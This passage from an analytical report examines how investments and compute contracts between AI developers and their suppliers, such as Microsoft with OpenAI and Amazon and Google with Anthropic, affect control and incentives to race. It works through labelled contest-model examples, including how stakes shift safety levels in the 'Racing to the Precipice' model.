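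The reports agree that Microsoft had accepted a limit but describe it differently. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) described a promise not to pursue AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by computation. It was already in force when Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He called it "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said the restriction would have expired in 2030.

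The cap on computation was probably the more effective part. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so a promise not to pursue it would be hard to enforce, but a company can measure how much computation it uses to train a model. Microsoft could still build smaller models under the cap, but could not compete with OpenAI's largest. A 27% stake only weakens an investor's reason to compete, whereas the contract kept Microsoft out of the most expensive part of the race altogether while its money and chips went to OpenAI.

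The October 2025 agreement removed the general restriction, and Microsoft announced a "superintelligence" team nine days later. The agreement still required Microsoft's models to stay below certain compute thresholds if the company used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before an AGI declaration. The companies described the thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they were unlikely to restrict Microsoft at first.

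Microsoft also kept extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Its licence to models and products runs through 2032 and includes models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030 or once AGI arrived, whichever came first. Another Fortune (2025) article reported that Microsoft would not receive the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models that OpenAI kept for research. The joint statement is less clear, because it groups models meant only for research or internal use with the research methods, to which Microsoft did have rights until the earlier date.

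Such a licence affects control because it makes the investor less dependent on the investee. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and therefore wanted access to the technology, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. With a licence, Microsoft can continue to offer OpenAI's existing models even if the two companies fall out, which gives it more bargaining power.

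Many of Microsoft's rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so it mattered who could declare that it had. OpenAI could benefit from an early declaration, and Microsoft reportedly feared one. The earlier contract used a test based partly on the profits a system could generate, and Microsoft had to approve the method for applying it. The October agreement instead required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

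In April 2026 the companies loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud. The payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so declaring AGI would not end them. The announcement, which OpenAI also published, does not mention the research methods, the compute thresholds or the expert panel. The companies would have to confirm whether those terms still apply.

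| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed, with compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Reportedly until 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Azure only | Azure only until AGI | Any cloud, but first on Azure |
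| Supply of computing power to OpenAI | Microsoft has right of first refusal | Right removed; OpenAI to buy $250bn more from Azure | Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap reported at $38bn |

### Dependence without rights

A supplier can influence a developer that has no practical alternative, whatever their contract allows. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Lichtenberg's report on the final prospectus. It also made about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces. Anthropic could lose both computing power and customers in a dispute with one of these companies.

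Having several suppliers reduces this risk. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so Google and Amazon each account for about 15%. OpenAI was more exposed in November 2023, when Microsoft was both its exclusive cloud provider and its largest investor. But the share of computing power a developer buys from an investor matters less than how quickly the developer could replace it. Moving a large model to a different company's chips takes time, and spare capacity may not be available.

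### A checklist for classifying a stake

A reviewer can work through these questions in order and stop at the first answer that shows the stake gives control. If a contract is secret or partly blacked out, the answer is "unknown", not "no".

1. **Can the investor cast most of the votes, choose most of the directors or dismiss the chief executive?** If so, the stake is controlling. Neither Amazon nor Google can do this at Anthropic, and Microsoft could not do it at OpenAI in 2023.
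2. **Does the investor have a veto?** If it covers budgets, training plans or model releases, treat the stake as controlling. If it covers only mergers or changes in structure, as Microsoft's did, the stake is influential.
3. **Does the investor have a director, an observer, or a right to notice or consultation?** Any of these makes the stake influential. Include people who sit on both boards.
4. **Does a contract limit where the investee buys computing power, or when and where it sells its models?** If so, the stake is influential. Check also whether the contract restricts the investor's own AI work, since that may affect the race more than the stake does.
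5. **Could the investee replace the investor's chips, sales channel and promised funding before it ran short?** If not, the stake is influential even without formal rights. On the public evidence, this is the main reason to put Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic in this group.
6. **Has the reviewer ruled out all of the above?** Only then is the stake silent.

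## Work out how a stake changes the incentive to race

An investor that owns 14% of its rival gains 14% less from beating it, if winning is worth the same to both companies. How the stake affects the investor's spending and the speed of the race depends on how the investee responds and how reliably extra spending wins the prize, so neither will necessarily fall by 14%. Economists study such questions with contest models, in which rivals each spend effort they cannot recover to win one prize. For AI developers, effort means chips, electricity and researchers' time.

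The worked examples below use simple, invented values in standard formulas. They show the direction and rough size of an effect, and are not forecasts of what any company will spend.

### If extra spending improves the odds

In the simplest contest, each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a company that makes 60% of the effort has a 60% chance of winning. The investor's effort is x, the investee's effort is y, their total is T, the prize is V and the stake is s.

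If the investor adds one unit of effort, its chance of winning rises from x/T to (x + 1)/(T + 1). The difference is close to y/T² when T is large. Each company keeps adding effort until the extra chance is worth no more than the unit costs. If a unit costs 1, they stop when:

- for the investor, (1 − s)V × y/T² = 1
- for the investee, V × x/T² = 1

The stake reduces the investor's prize to (1 − s)V. The investor also bears a share of the investee's costs, but it can't control them, so they don't affect its choice.

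The two equations together give x = (1 − s)y. Substituting this back gives y = V(1 − s)/(2 − s)² and x = V(1 − s)²/(2 − s)².

With a prize of 100 and no stake, each company spends 25. If one company owns 14% of the other, the investor spends 21.4 (14.5% less) and the investee spends 24.9 (0.6% less), so total spending falls by 7.5%. If each company owns 14% of the other, both spend 21.5 and total spending falls by 14%.

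When the investor eases off, the investee hardly reacts because two effects cancel out. The investor's restraint makes each unit of the investee's effort count for more, but also leaves the investee less to gain by spending extra. If the companies start unequal, an investee that is behind spends slightly more because it now has a better chance, while one that is already ahead spends less.

Applied to the stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, the same formula gives these changes in effort, on the assumption that the investor and investee are equals with no other rivals:

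| One-way stake | Investor's effort | Investee's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% (Google in Anthropic) | −13.8% | −0.5% | −7.2% |
| 14.6% (Amazon in Anthropic) | −15.1% | −0.6% | −7.9% |
| 23.6% (Amazon, if all notes convert) | −25.0% | −1.8% | −13.4% |
| 27% (Microsoft in OpenAI, 2025) | −28.8% | −2.4% | −15.6% |

Winning is unlikely to be worth the same to both companies, and this difference can matter more than the size of the stake. The investor's gain from beating the investee is the value of its own win minus its share of the value of the investee's win. Suppose winning would be worth 50 to Amazon and 200 to Anthropic. Amazon's 14.6% stake would bring it 29 if Anthropic won, so its gain from beating Anthropic would fall by 58%, from 50 to 21. If winning were worth 400 to Google because it also protected Google's search business, a 13.4% stake in Anthropic would reduce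 Google's gain by less than 7%. A reviewer should therefore compare what the stake would be worth if the investee won with what winning would be worth to the investor.

### If the highest spender always wins

In some markets, a company with even a small lead wins everything. Economists model these markets as all-pay auctions, in which every company pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) analyzes how a silent stake affects such a contest. Its examples include markets with strong network effects, where companies compete to become a natural monopoly.

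Suppose winning is worth 10 to the leading company, 9 to the follower and 5 to a third company. No company can settle on a predictable level of effort, because a rival could beat it with slightly more. So each company varies its effort at random, and only its average effort is predictable.

The follower never spends more than 9, so the leader doesn't need to either. The leader picks its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 9 equally likely, for an average of 4.5. The follower's expected winnings then equal its spending at every level up to 9, so it is willing to compete at any of them. The leader can guarantee itself a profit of about 1 by spending 9, so spending less must earn it the same on average. This happens if the follower stays out 10% of the time and otherwise picks its effort at random from the same range, for an average of 4.05. Total effort averages 8.55. The third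 company stays out because it would have to outspend both of the others for a prize worth only 5 to it.

Now suppose the leader buys 5% of the follower. The leader collects 0.45 if the follower wins, so winning is worth only 9.55 more than losing. This makes the contest closer, and the follower stays out less than 6% of the time. The follower's average effort rises to 4.24 while the leader's stays at 4.5, so the small stake makes the race slightly faster.

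Total effort rises with the leader's stake until the leader owns a ninth of the follower, when both gain 9 from winning. With a larger stake, the leader has less to gain than the follower and total effort falls, but it stays above its original level until the stake reaches about 14.5%.

| Stake | Leader's average effort | Follower's average effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
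| Leader owns 5% of follower | 4.50 | 4.24 | 8.74 |
| Leader owns 11.1% of follower | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| Leader owns 14% of follower | 4.24 | 4.37 | 8.61 |
| Leader owns 30% of follower | 2.96 | 3.65 | 6.61 |
| Follower owns 10% of leader | 4.00 | 3.20 | 7.20 |
| Follower owns 14% of leader | 3.80 | 2.89 | 6.69 |

If the follower invests in the leader, even a small stake slows the race. The follower already had less to gain than the leader, and the stake widens that gap. The leader can then spend less and still win more often.

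The effect of a stake therefore depends on which company is ahead. If Anthropic leads Amazon, Amazon's stake should reduce both companies' effort. If Google is slightly ahead of Anthropic, a Google stake of the same size could leave total effort unchanged or raise it. A stake can also change who is likely to win. In the example, the leader's chance of winning falls from 55% to 41% when it owns 30% of the follower. This could affect safety if one company is more careful than the other.

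In *Competitive effect of cross-shareholdings in all-pay auctions with complete information*, Fu and Lu (2013) also found that shareholdings between two unequal bidders can raise total effort, which goes up and down as the stakes grow. But these results assume that each company knows what winning is worth to the other. When companies lack that information and each owns part of its rival, the stakes dampen competition, according to *The all-pay auction with cross-shareholdings* (2007). AI developers are probably somewhere in between, because they can read about each other's spending in company filings but know much less about each other's unreleased models.

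The proportional contest is a better starting point for most stakes, because AI developers with similar models can all attract customers. The all-pay auction is more relevant if a reviewer believes the first company to reach some level of capability will take most of the market.

### What the stake does to safety

Both contests measure effort but leave out the temptation to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that temptation. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

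Three quantities determine how careful the teams are: the number of teams, n; the weight of capability, m; and enmity, e. The weight of capability is the largest capability a team can have. If it is small, teams differ little in skill and can gain a lot by cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

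In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams are equally careful and one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/m. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e, because the AI has to work for the win to be worth anything. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

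safety = m/(en)

If m is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution.

With two teams, m = 0.5 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. A stake in a rival makes losing less painful, so one way to include it is to lower e from 1 to 1 − s, where s is the share each team owns of the other. If each team owns 14% of the other, e falls to 0.86, the safety level rises to 0.29 and the risk falls to about 71%.

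Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, so their formula doesn't cover a one-way stake. Solving the same model with e = 0.86 for the investor and e = 1 for the investee gives a risk of about 72.5%. Safety levels rise from 0.25 to 0.28 for the investor and 0.27 for the investee. The investee takes more care, even though its own incentives haven't changed, because its rival is less reckless.

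A 14% stake therefore reduces the risk, but most of it remains. The starting value of e = 1 is extreme, since few companies would consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.5, the risk would be 50% before anyone bought a stake. The calculation is more useful for comparing changes than for estimating the level of risk. Armstrong and colleagues also solved versions in which teams know their own or each other's capabilities, and got different answers.

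### Whose profits the decision-makers count

All these calculations assume that the investor's managers value a dollar of profit from the stake as much as a dollar from their own business, and that the investee's managers ignore the investor's profits. Neither assumption is certain to hold, and Salop and O'Brien's distinction between financial interest and control provides a way to check them.

*Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2020) restates their model, in which managers maximise a weighted average of what their company's owners earn from all their holdings, with more weight on owners who have more control. The weight that managers put on a rival's profits is one sum divided by another. The first sum adds up each owner's control over the managers' company multiplied by that owner's share of the rival. The second is the same, but uses each owner's share of the managers'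 own company instead.

Because Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, its control counts as zero and Anthropic's managers put no weight on Amazon's profits. If Amazon kept its 14.6% stake but controlled Anthropic completely, it would receive all of each extra dollar it earned itself but only 14.6 cents of each extra dollar Anthropic earned. Anthropic's managers would then treat a dollar of profit at Amazon as worth almost seven dollars of profit at Anthropic.

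After a full merger, the two dollars would count equally. Control combined with a small economic interest can therefore hold back an investee more than a takeover would, because the owner has little to lose if the investee fails. Holding the investee back could also leave another developer without a serious rival. A reviewer therefore needs to establish who controls the investee before using any of these formulas.

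The weight a company puts on a rival's profits also depends on who owns the stake. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) compares three arrangements. If two companies each own 14% of the other without control, each puts a weight of 0.14 on the other's profits. If instead each company has a main shareholder who owns 86% of it and 14% of the other, the weight is 0.16 when the smaller holdings carry no control. The weight is 0.32 when control is proportional to shares, because each company's managers then also answer to the other company's main shareholder.

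Common owners could lead Amazon or Google to give Anthropic's profits more weight than their direct stakes suggest, since index funds will own shares in all three. Vives cites an estimate that the average weight large US companies put on each other's profits rose from about 0.35 in 1985 to 0.70 in 2015. The estimate assumes that shareholders control companies in proportion to their holdings, but O'Brien (2019) says in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that how ownership translates into control is unsettled. It is safer to start with the direct stake and treat common ownership as a possible addition.

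The weight can also be smaller than the stake. A chief executive may care about the value of the company's shares in a rival, but the head of its model team may be judged only on whether the next model beats the rival's. The stake would then affect how much money the team receives, but not how cautiously it behaves. A reviewer can check this by finding out who sets the research budget, who approves releases and what determines their pay.

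### If one company's research helps the other

In the analysis so far, one company's effort affects the other only by reducing its chance of winning. But research can also help a rival, for example through published papers or staff who change jobs. Economists call this a spillover. Spillovers give a company with a stake in its rival a reason to do more research, because it owns part of the rival's benefit.

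López and Vives modeled companies that choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their costs. When companies own parts of each other, they produce less to avoid pushing down each other's prices. A company that sells less gains less from lowering its costs, so it has less reason to do research. But each company also shares in the benefits its research brings to the other, which gives it more reason to do research.

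The size of each effect is easy to work out for two companies that own equal shares of each other, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let b be the fraction of one company's research that benefits the other. At unchanged costs, stakes of s multiply each company's output by 3/(3 + s) and the value of research per unit of output by (1 + sb). The incentive to do research is therefore multiplied by:

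3(1 + sb)/(3 + s)

This is greater than 1 only if b is more than a third. With stakes of 14%, the incentive rises by about 2% if half of all research spills over and falls by about 2% if only a fifth does. For n companies the threshold is 1/(n + 1), so it drops to a fifth when there are four.

López and Vives cite estimates that the average spillover among US companies is 0.4 to 0.5, above the threshold, but the figure varies widely between industries and the data end in 2001. AI developers publish fewer of their methods than they used to, so their spillovers may have fallen. The result also depends on demand. If sales drop steeply after a small price rise and then level off, shared ownership can reduce research at any level of spillover.

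The formula describes mutual stakes, but most stakes in AI developers are one-way. *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2024) allows for unequal stakes. In its model, two companies each choose how much to invest in an innovation that may fail, and then compete on price. A company makes money only if it alone succeeds. If both succeed or both fail, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

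They found that a larger stake makes the investor invest less and the investee invest more. The investor holds back because it owns part of the investee, and its own success would destroy the value of the investee's success. The investee invests more because it would gain more from succeeding. Suppose a unit costs 1 to make with the old technology and nothing with the new one, which only the investee has. An investor with a 14% stake could undercut a price of p and earn p − 1, or leave the market to the investee and collect 0.14p. It prefers to leave the market to the investee at any price up to 1.16. Without the stake, the investee could not charge more than 1.

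If achieving a probability q of success costs q², each company chooses a one-in-three chance of success when there is no stake. A one-way stake of 14% lowers the investor's chance to 24% and raises the investee's to 44%. The probability that at least one succeeds rises slightly, from 56% to 58%, even though the investor has received no information and the investee has received no money.

The result reverses if the innovation is so good that, even without the stake, its owner could charge as much as customers are willing to pay. The stake then can't increase the investee's prize, but it still discourages the investor. In the same example, the probability of at least one success falls to about 55%. Shelegia and Spiegel's model suggests that a stake could speed up work on ordinary model improvements, where rivals' prices limit what a developer can charge, and slow down work on a breakthrough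 that no rival can match.

### Where the assumptions fail

Some of what a company gains from a better model comes from new customers rather than from its rival, so a stake reduces the incentive to race by less than it would in a contest with a fixed prize. If only half of the investor's gain from winning comes out of the investee's profits, a 14% stake reduces the investor's incentive by 7% instead of 14%. If the two companies sell to different customers, the stake has almost no effect on racing.

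The contests also assume that the investment doesn't lower the investee's cost of effort. In the proportional contest, a 14% stake stops slowing the race once the investee's cost per unit of effort falls by about 16%. A discount on chips could have that effect. Cash alone might not, because a developer that can raise the same money elsewhere has no reason to spend more just because it came from a rival. A reviewer should also check whether the investor bought new shares or existing ones, because the money for existing shares goes to the employees or other investors who sold them, not to the developer.

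Money may not be the main reason for racing. Some developers want to be first for prestige, or because they think their rivals would use powerful AI badly. If half the value of winning comes from these motives, a stake again has only half the effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such motives raise e, and they note that e could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A share of the rival's profits would do little to change such a team's behaviour.

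The most important assumption is that there is no third rival. In a proportional contest between three equal companies, one of which owns 14% of another, the investor puts in 12% less effort, but the other two each put in about 2% more. Total effort falls by only 2.4%, compared with 7.5% when there are two companies.

Anthropic's case involves at least four developers, including Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose these four are equals, Amazon and Google each own 14% of Anthropic, and we ignore Amazon's small stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Google then each spend about 10% less, Anthropic and OpenAI each spend about 5% more, and total spending falls by 2.5%. OpenAI speeds up as much as Anthropic, although nobody in the example has invested in it. Konrad points out that in ordinary markets, too, most of the benefit of an investor's restraint tends to go to the investee and to outsiders.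 A company is therefore unlikely to buy a stake mainly to slow the race.

In the all-pay auction, the third company's strength limits how far the race can slow. If the follower owns 20% of the leader and the third company values the prize at 5, total effort falls from 8.55 to 5.95. If the third company values it at 8, the follower drops out and the third company takes its place, so total effort falls only to 7.20.

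An extra rival also raises the risk of disaster, from 75% to 83% when a third team joins the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each team would in effect have to own a third of each rival's success to bring the risk back to 75%. In this model, a 14% stake that keeps an additional developer in the race therefore adds more risk than it removes by making the teams less hostile.

Cross-investment could also keep rivals out. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) studied companies deciding whether to enter a new market and found that more shared ownership between them usually means fewer entrants. An investor with a large stake in one developer might decide not to build a competing model. But many investments in AI developers have gone to young companies that needed large amounts of capital to compete. To decide which effect is stronger, a reviewer needs to know whether the investee could have stayed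 in the race without the investor's money, and whether the investor would have built more of its own models without the stake.

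## Add what the investor earns from selling compute

Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic whether or not it wins the race. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $230 billion on their clouds, and both companies take a fee when customers buy Claude through them. While an ownership stake gives an investor a reason to hold back its own models, selling compute can also give it a reason to want its rival to spend more.

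### How the money goes round

Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, and in the same deal Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic gets up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, which needs about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. The deal covers several generations of Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs, so Amazon can profit from the chips as well as from renting them out.

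A compute-for-equity deal like this can start a cycle. Amazon builds data centers for Anthropic and earns revenue as each block of capacity opens. Anthropic uses the capacity to train larger models and serve more customers, which raises the value of its shares. Amazon records a gain on its stake and has more reason to invest again. In this case, Amazon invested another $5 billion within weeks, at a valuation almost three times as high. Anthropic had barely begun to use the new capacity by then, so the growth of its existing business probably explains most of the rise in valuation.

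Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and $121.3 billion to Google over a little more than seven, "regardless of actual usage", according to the final prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that these minimums average $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for further capacity on Google's chips, some of it supplied by other companies.

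Each developer had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff's study called "circular spending". Part of the investment was therefore in effect computing power. Staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one investor had said publicly that its own were separate. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

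Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the company's cloud services, and those services cost $3.5 billion to provide. The investor has acquired $5 billion of shares for $3.5 billion, while a pension fund would pay the full $5 billion. The saving is real only if the developer would otherwise have bought its compute elsewhere and the investor had no other customer for the capacity.

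One investor in the FTC staff's study expected to recover at least its capital cost even if the developer ran out of money, by reselling the infrastructure or using it internally. An investor with that protection can back a developer that a purely financial investor would consider too risky, which could add a competitor to the race.

In the early deals, most of the invested money could return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. The study cited public reports that Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud, when Google had invested $2.55 billion, and at least $4 billion to Amazon's, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's second $4 billion investment. By November 2026, Anthropic's commitments were about six times what Amazon had invested and nearly four times what Google had. The investors' money can now cover only a small part of these commitments,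 and Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

### Fees on the rival's sales

Many companies buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. These sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. In 2025, Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters calculation cited by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

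The rate may have risen since. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue in that period was $16.3 billion and that 48% of it, or about $7.8 billion, came through the marketplaces. If all the fees came from those sales, they averaged at least a third of the price. The $2.7 billion may include other kinds of commission, so a reviewer should check the contracts for the rate.

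A fee reduces the investor's own incentive to race much as a stake does, because the investor collects it only if the rival's models sell. In the earlier example, winning was worth 50 to Amazon and 200 to Anthropic. A fee of 16 cents per dollar on 44% of sales comes to about 7% of total sales. If Amazon received 7% of the 200, it would collect 14 when Anthropic won, and its 14.6% stake would bring it another 27 from the remaining 186. Amazon would then gain 9 from beating Anthropic, compared with 21 with the stake alone and 50 with neither. This overstates the effect, since three cloud companies share the fees.

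The cloud companies also collect customers' payments on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were handling 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. When Amazon's remaining loan notes mature, it can deduct what Anthropic owes it from certain payments it owes Anthropic instead of waiting for cash, according to Zinner. This makes lending to Anthropic safer for Amazon than for a bank that can't make such deductions.

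### When more spending by a rival benefits the investor

The calculation below extends the proportional contest, in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, to include the investor's profit from selling compute. It uses invented values for illustration and is not a published result.

Let A be what winning is worth to the investor, B what it is worth to the rival, and m the investor's profit on each dollar the rival spends on compute. As before, x is the investor's effort and T the total. One more dollar of spending by the rival has two effects on the investor:

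- it brings in a profit of m
- it lowers the investor's chance of winning by about x/T², which costs the investor A × x/T²

The rival keeps spending until one more dollar brings in exactly a dollar, which means B × x/T² = 1. At that point x/T² equals 1/B, so the investor's loss is A/B. The investor therefore benefits from the extra dollar only if:

m > A/B

The table applies this condition to four investors that each make a 30% profit on the rival's purchases.

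| Investor | Value of winning to investor | Value of winning to rival | Margin needed | Effect of rival's extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier with no models | 0 | 200 | Above 0% | +$0.30 |
| Competitor with less to gain | 50 | 200 | Above 25% | +$0.05 |
| Equal competitor | 200 | 200 | Above 100% | −$0.70 |
| Competitor with more to gain | 400 | 200 | Above 200% | −$1.70 |

A compute supplier that builds no models always gains, but an equal competitor never does, because it can't make more than a dollar of profit on a dollar of sales.

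The size of the investor's stake doesn't appear in the condition because the last dollar the rival chooses to spend brings in as much as it costs, leaving the rival's profit and the investor's share of it unchanged. The margin changes how much the investor wants its rival to spend. In this contest, it doesn't change how much the investor spends on its own models, because the investor earns the margin however hard it competes.

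The investor can act on that wish by offering a discount. In the last section's example, a discount of about 16% on the investee's compute cancels the slowing effect of a 14% stake. A supplier with a 30% margin could offer that discount and still make a profit. FTC staff found that some investors gave their partners discounts significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones.

Other developers in the race make the condition easier to meet. With two companies, everything the rival gains comes at the investor's expense. With four equal developers, the investor bears a third of the loss and the other two bear the rest, so the investor would benefit from the rival's extra spending if the investor's margin on compute sales were above 33%. A company in Google's position could then gain at OpenAI's expense by helping Anthropic spend more.

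But the investor earns its margin only on what the rival buys from it. Amazon's minimum is about 12% of the $900.9 billion in purchases and leases reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Amazon received 12 cents of each extra dollar Anthropic spent, a 30% margin would bring it less than 4 cents. The investor's gain is also only the difference between that profit and what it could make by selling the capacity to someone else or using it for its own models. When compute is scarce, that difference may be close to zero.

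The margin matters most while the companies are negotiating a contract. Once Anthropic owes Amazon a minimum payment, Amazon receives it whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and receives more only if Anthropic's spending passes the minimum.

For Amazon as a whole, the stake in Anthropic is worth much more than the contract. A 30% margin on $110 billion would bring in $33 billion over ten years, while the shares were worth $161 billion at the listing. But the managers who allocate chips and negotiate discounts usually run the cloud business. If Amazon judges them on cloud sales, the contract may influence their decisions more than the stake does.

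### Variants of the deal

Chip companies are the closest real examples of the table's supplier that builds no models, although Nvidia does publish some. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI put Nvidia's systems into use. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. The first plan would have rewarded OpenAI directly for installing more chips, whereas a simple share purchase gives OpenAI money that it could also spend on other things.

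Nvidia can also profit when a developer it invests in buys compute from another company that uses Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The minimum in Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is now $44.9 billion. Microsoft in turn buys chips from Nvidia.

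AMD's deal with OpenAI reverses the usual arrangement by letting the customer take a stake in the seller. The warrants AMD announced in October 2025 let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as it orders up to six gigawatts of chips. The last batch also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. At that price, the full warrant would be worth about $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The warrants work like a discount that grows with the size of the order. They also give OpenAI a small reason to welcome AMD's sales to other developers, including rivals.

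Broadcom lends Anthropic money to lease Broadcom's own chips, accepting notes for up to $42 billion in place of payments on an equipment lease. Rijo found in the contract that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years. Anthropic gets chips sooner than it could pay for them, but because it can't take any of the loan in cash, it can't redirect the money to staff, safety work or another supplier.

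OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, more than 20 times what Microsoft had invested in it by then. The commitment was part of the agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure, not a condition of new funding. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) still counted the full $250 billion in November 2026, after the companies had loosened other parts of their partnership. OpenAI has no public prospectus, and any cancellation terms in most of its compute contracts are undisclosed.

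A company can find it worthwhile to sell compute to a competitor without owning a stake in it. SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic, although its Grok models compete with Claude and it did not take part in Anthropic's share placement. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX.

| Supplier and developer | What the supplier provides besides compute | What the developer agreed to buy | How the developer can leave |
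|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | $18bn invested, up to $15bn more | At least $110bn by April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Google, Anthropic | $33bn invested, about $10bn more | At least $121.3bn by July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | $1bn in the placement, plus any earlier purchases | At least $44.9bn by mid-2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
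| Broadcom, Anthropic | Up to $42bn in notes, $1bn in shares | Chip lease | Not given |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | No investment reported | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $11.6bn invested by Sept 2025 | $250bn | Not disclosed |
| AMD, OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160m shares | Up to 6 gigawatts of chips | Not disclosed |

The $10 billion for Google is an estimate. Google had offered up to $20 billion in further financing. That amount would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares at the listing, which it did.

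### Why commitments make slowing down expensive

A developer that slows down normally saves money, which makes up for part of what it loses to its rivals. A fixed spending commitment removes that saving. In the contest between two equal companies, each spends 25 to win a prize of 100. Suppose one cuts its spending to 15 while the other still spends 25. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 37.5%, which lowers its expected winnings by 12.5. It also saves 10, so it loses only 2.5 overall. If it must pay the full 25 anyway, it saves nothing and loses 12.5, five times as much.

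If both companies cut to 15, each still has a 50% chance of winning. With fixed commitments, they save no money by cutting, but they also lose nothing. Fixed commitments therefore discourage a developer from slowing down alone much more than they discourage an agreed slowdown.

Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Most of its business customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. If customers prefer the newest models, a delayed release could reduce Anthropic's revenue without reducing its compute bills.

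A slowdown could also delay new funding. Google can defer part of its remaining financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's next payments depend on capacity milestones. Anthropic would then have to pay Google and Amazon the same bills with less funding from them.

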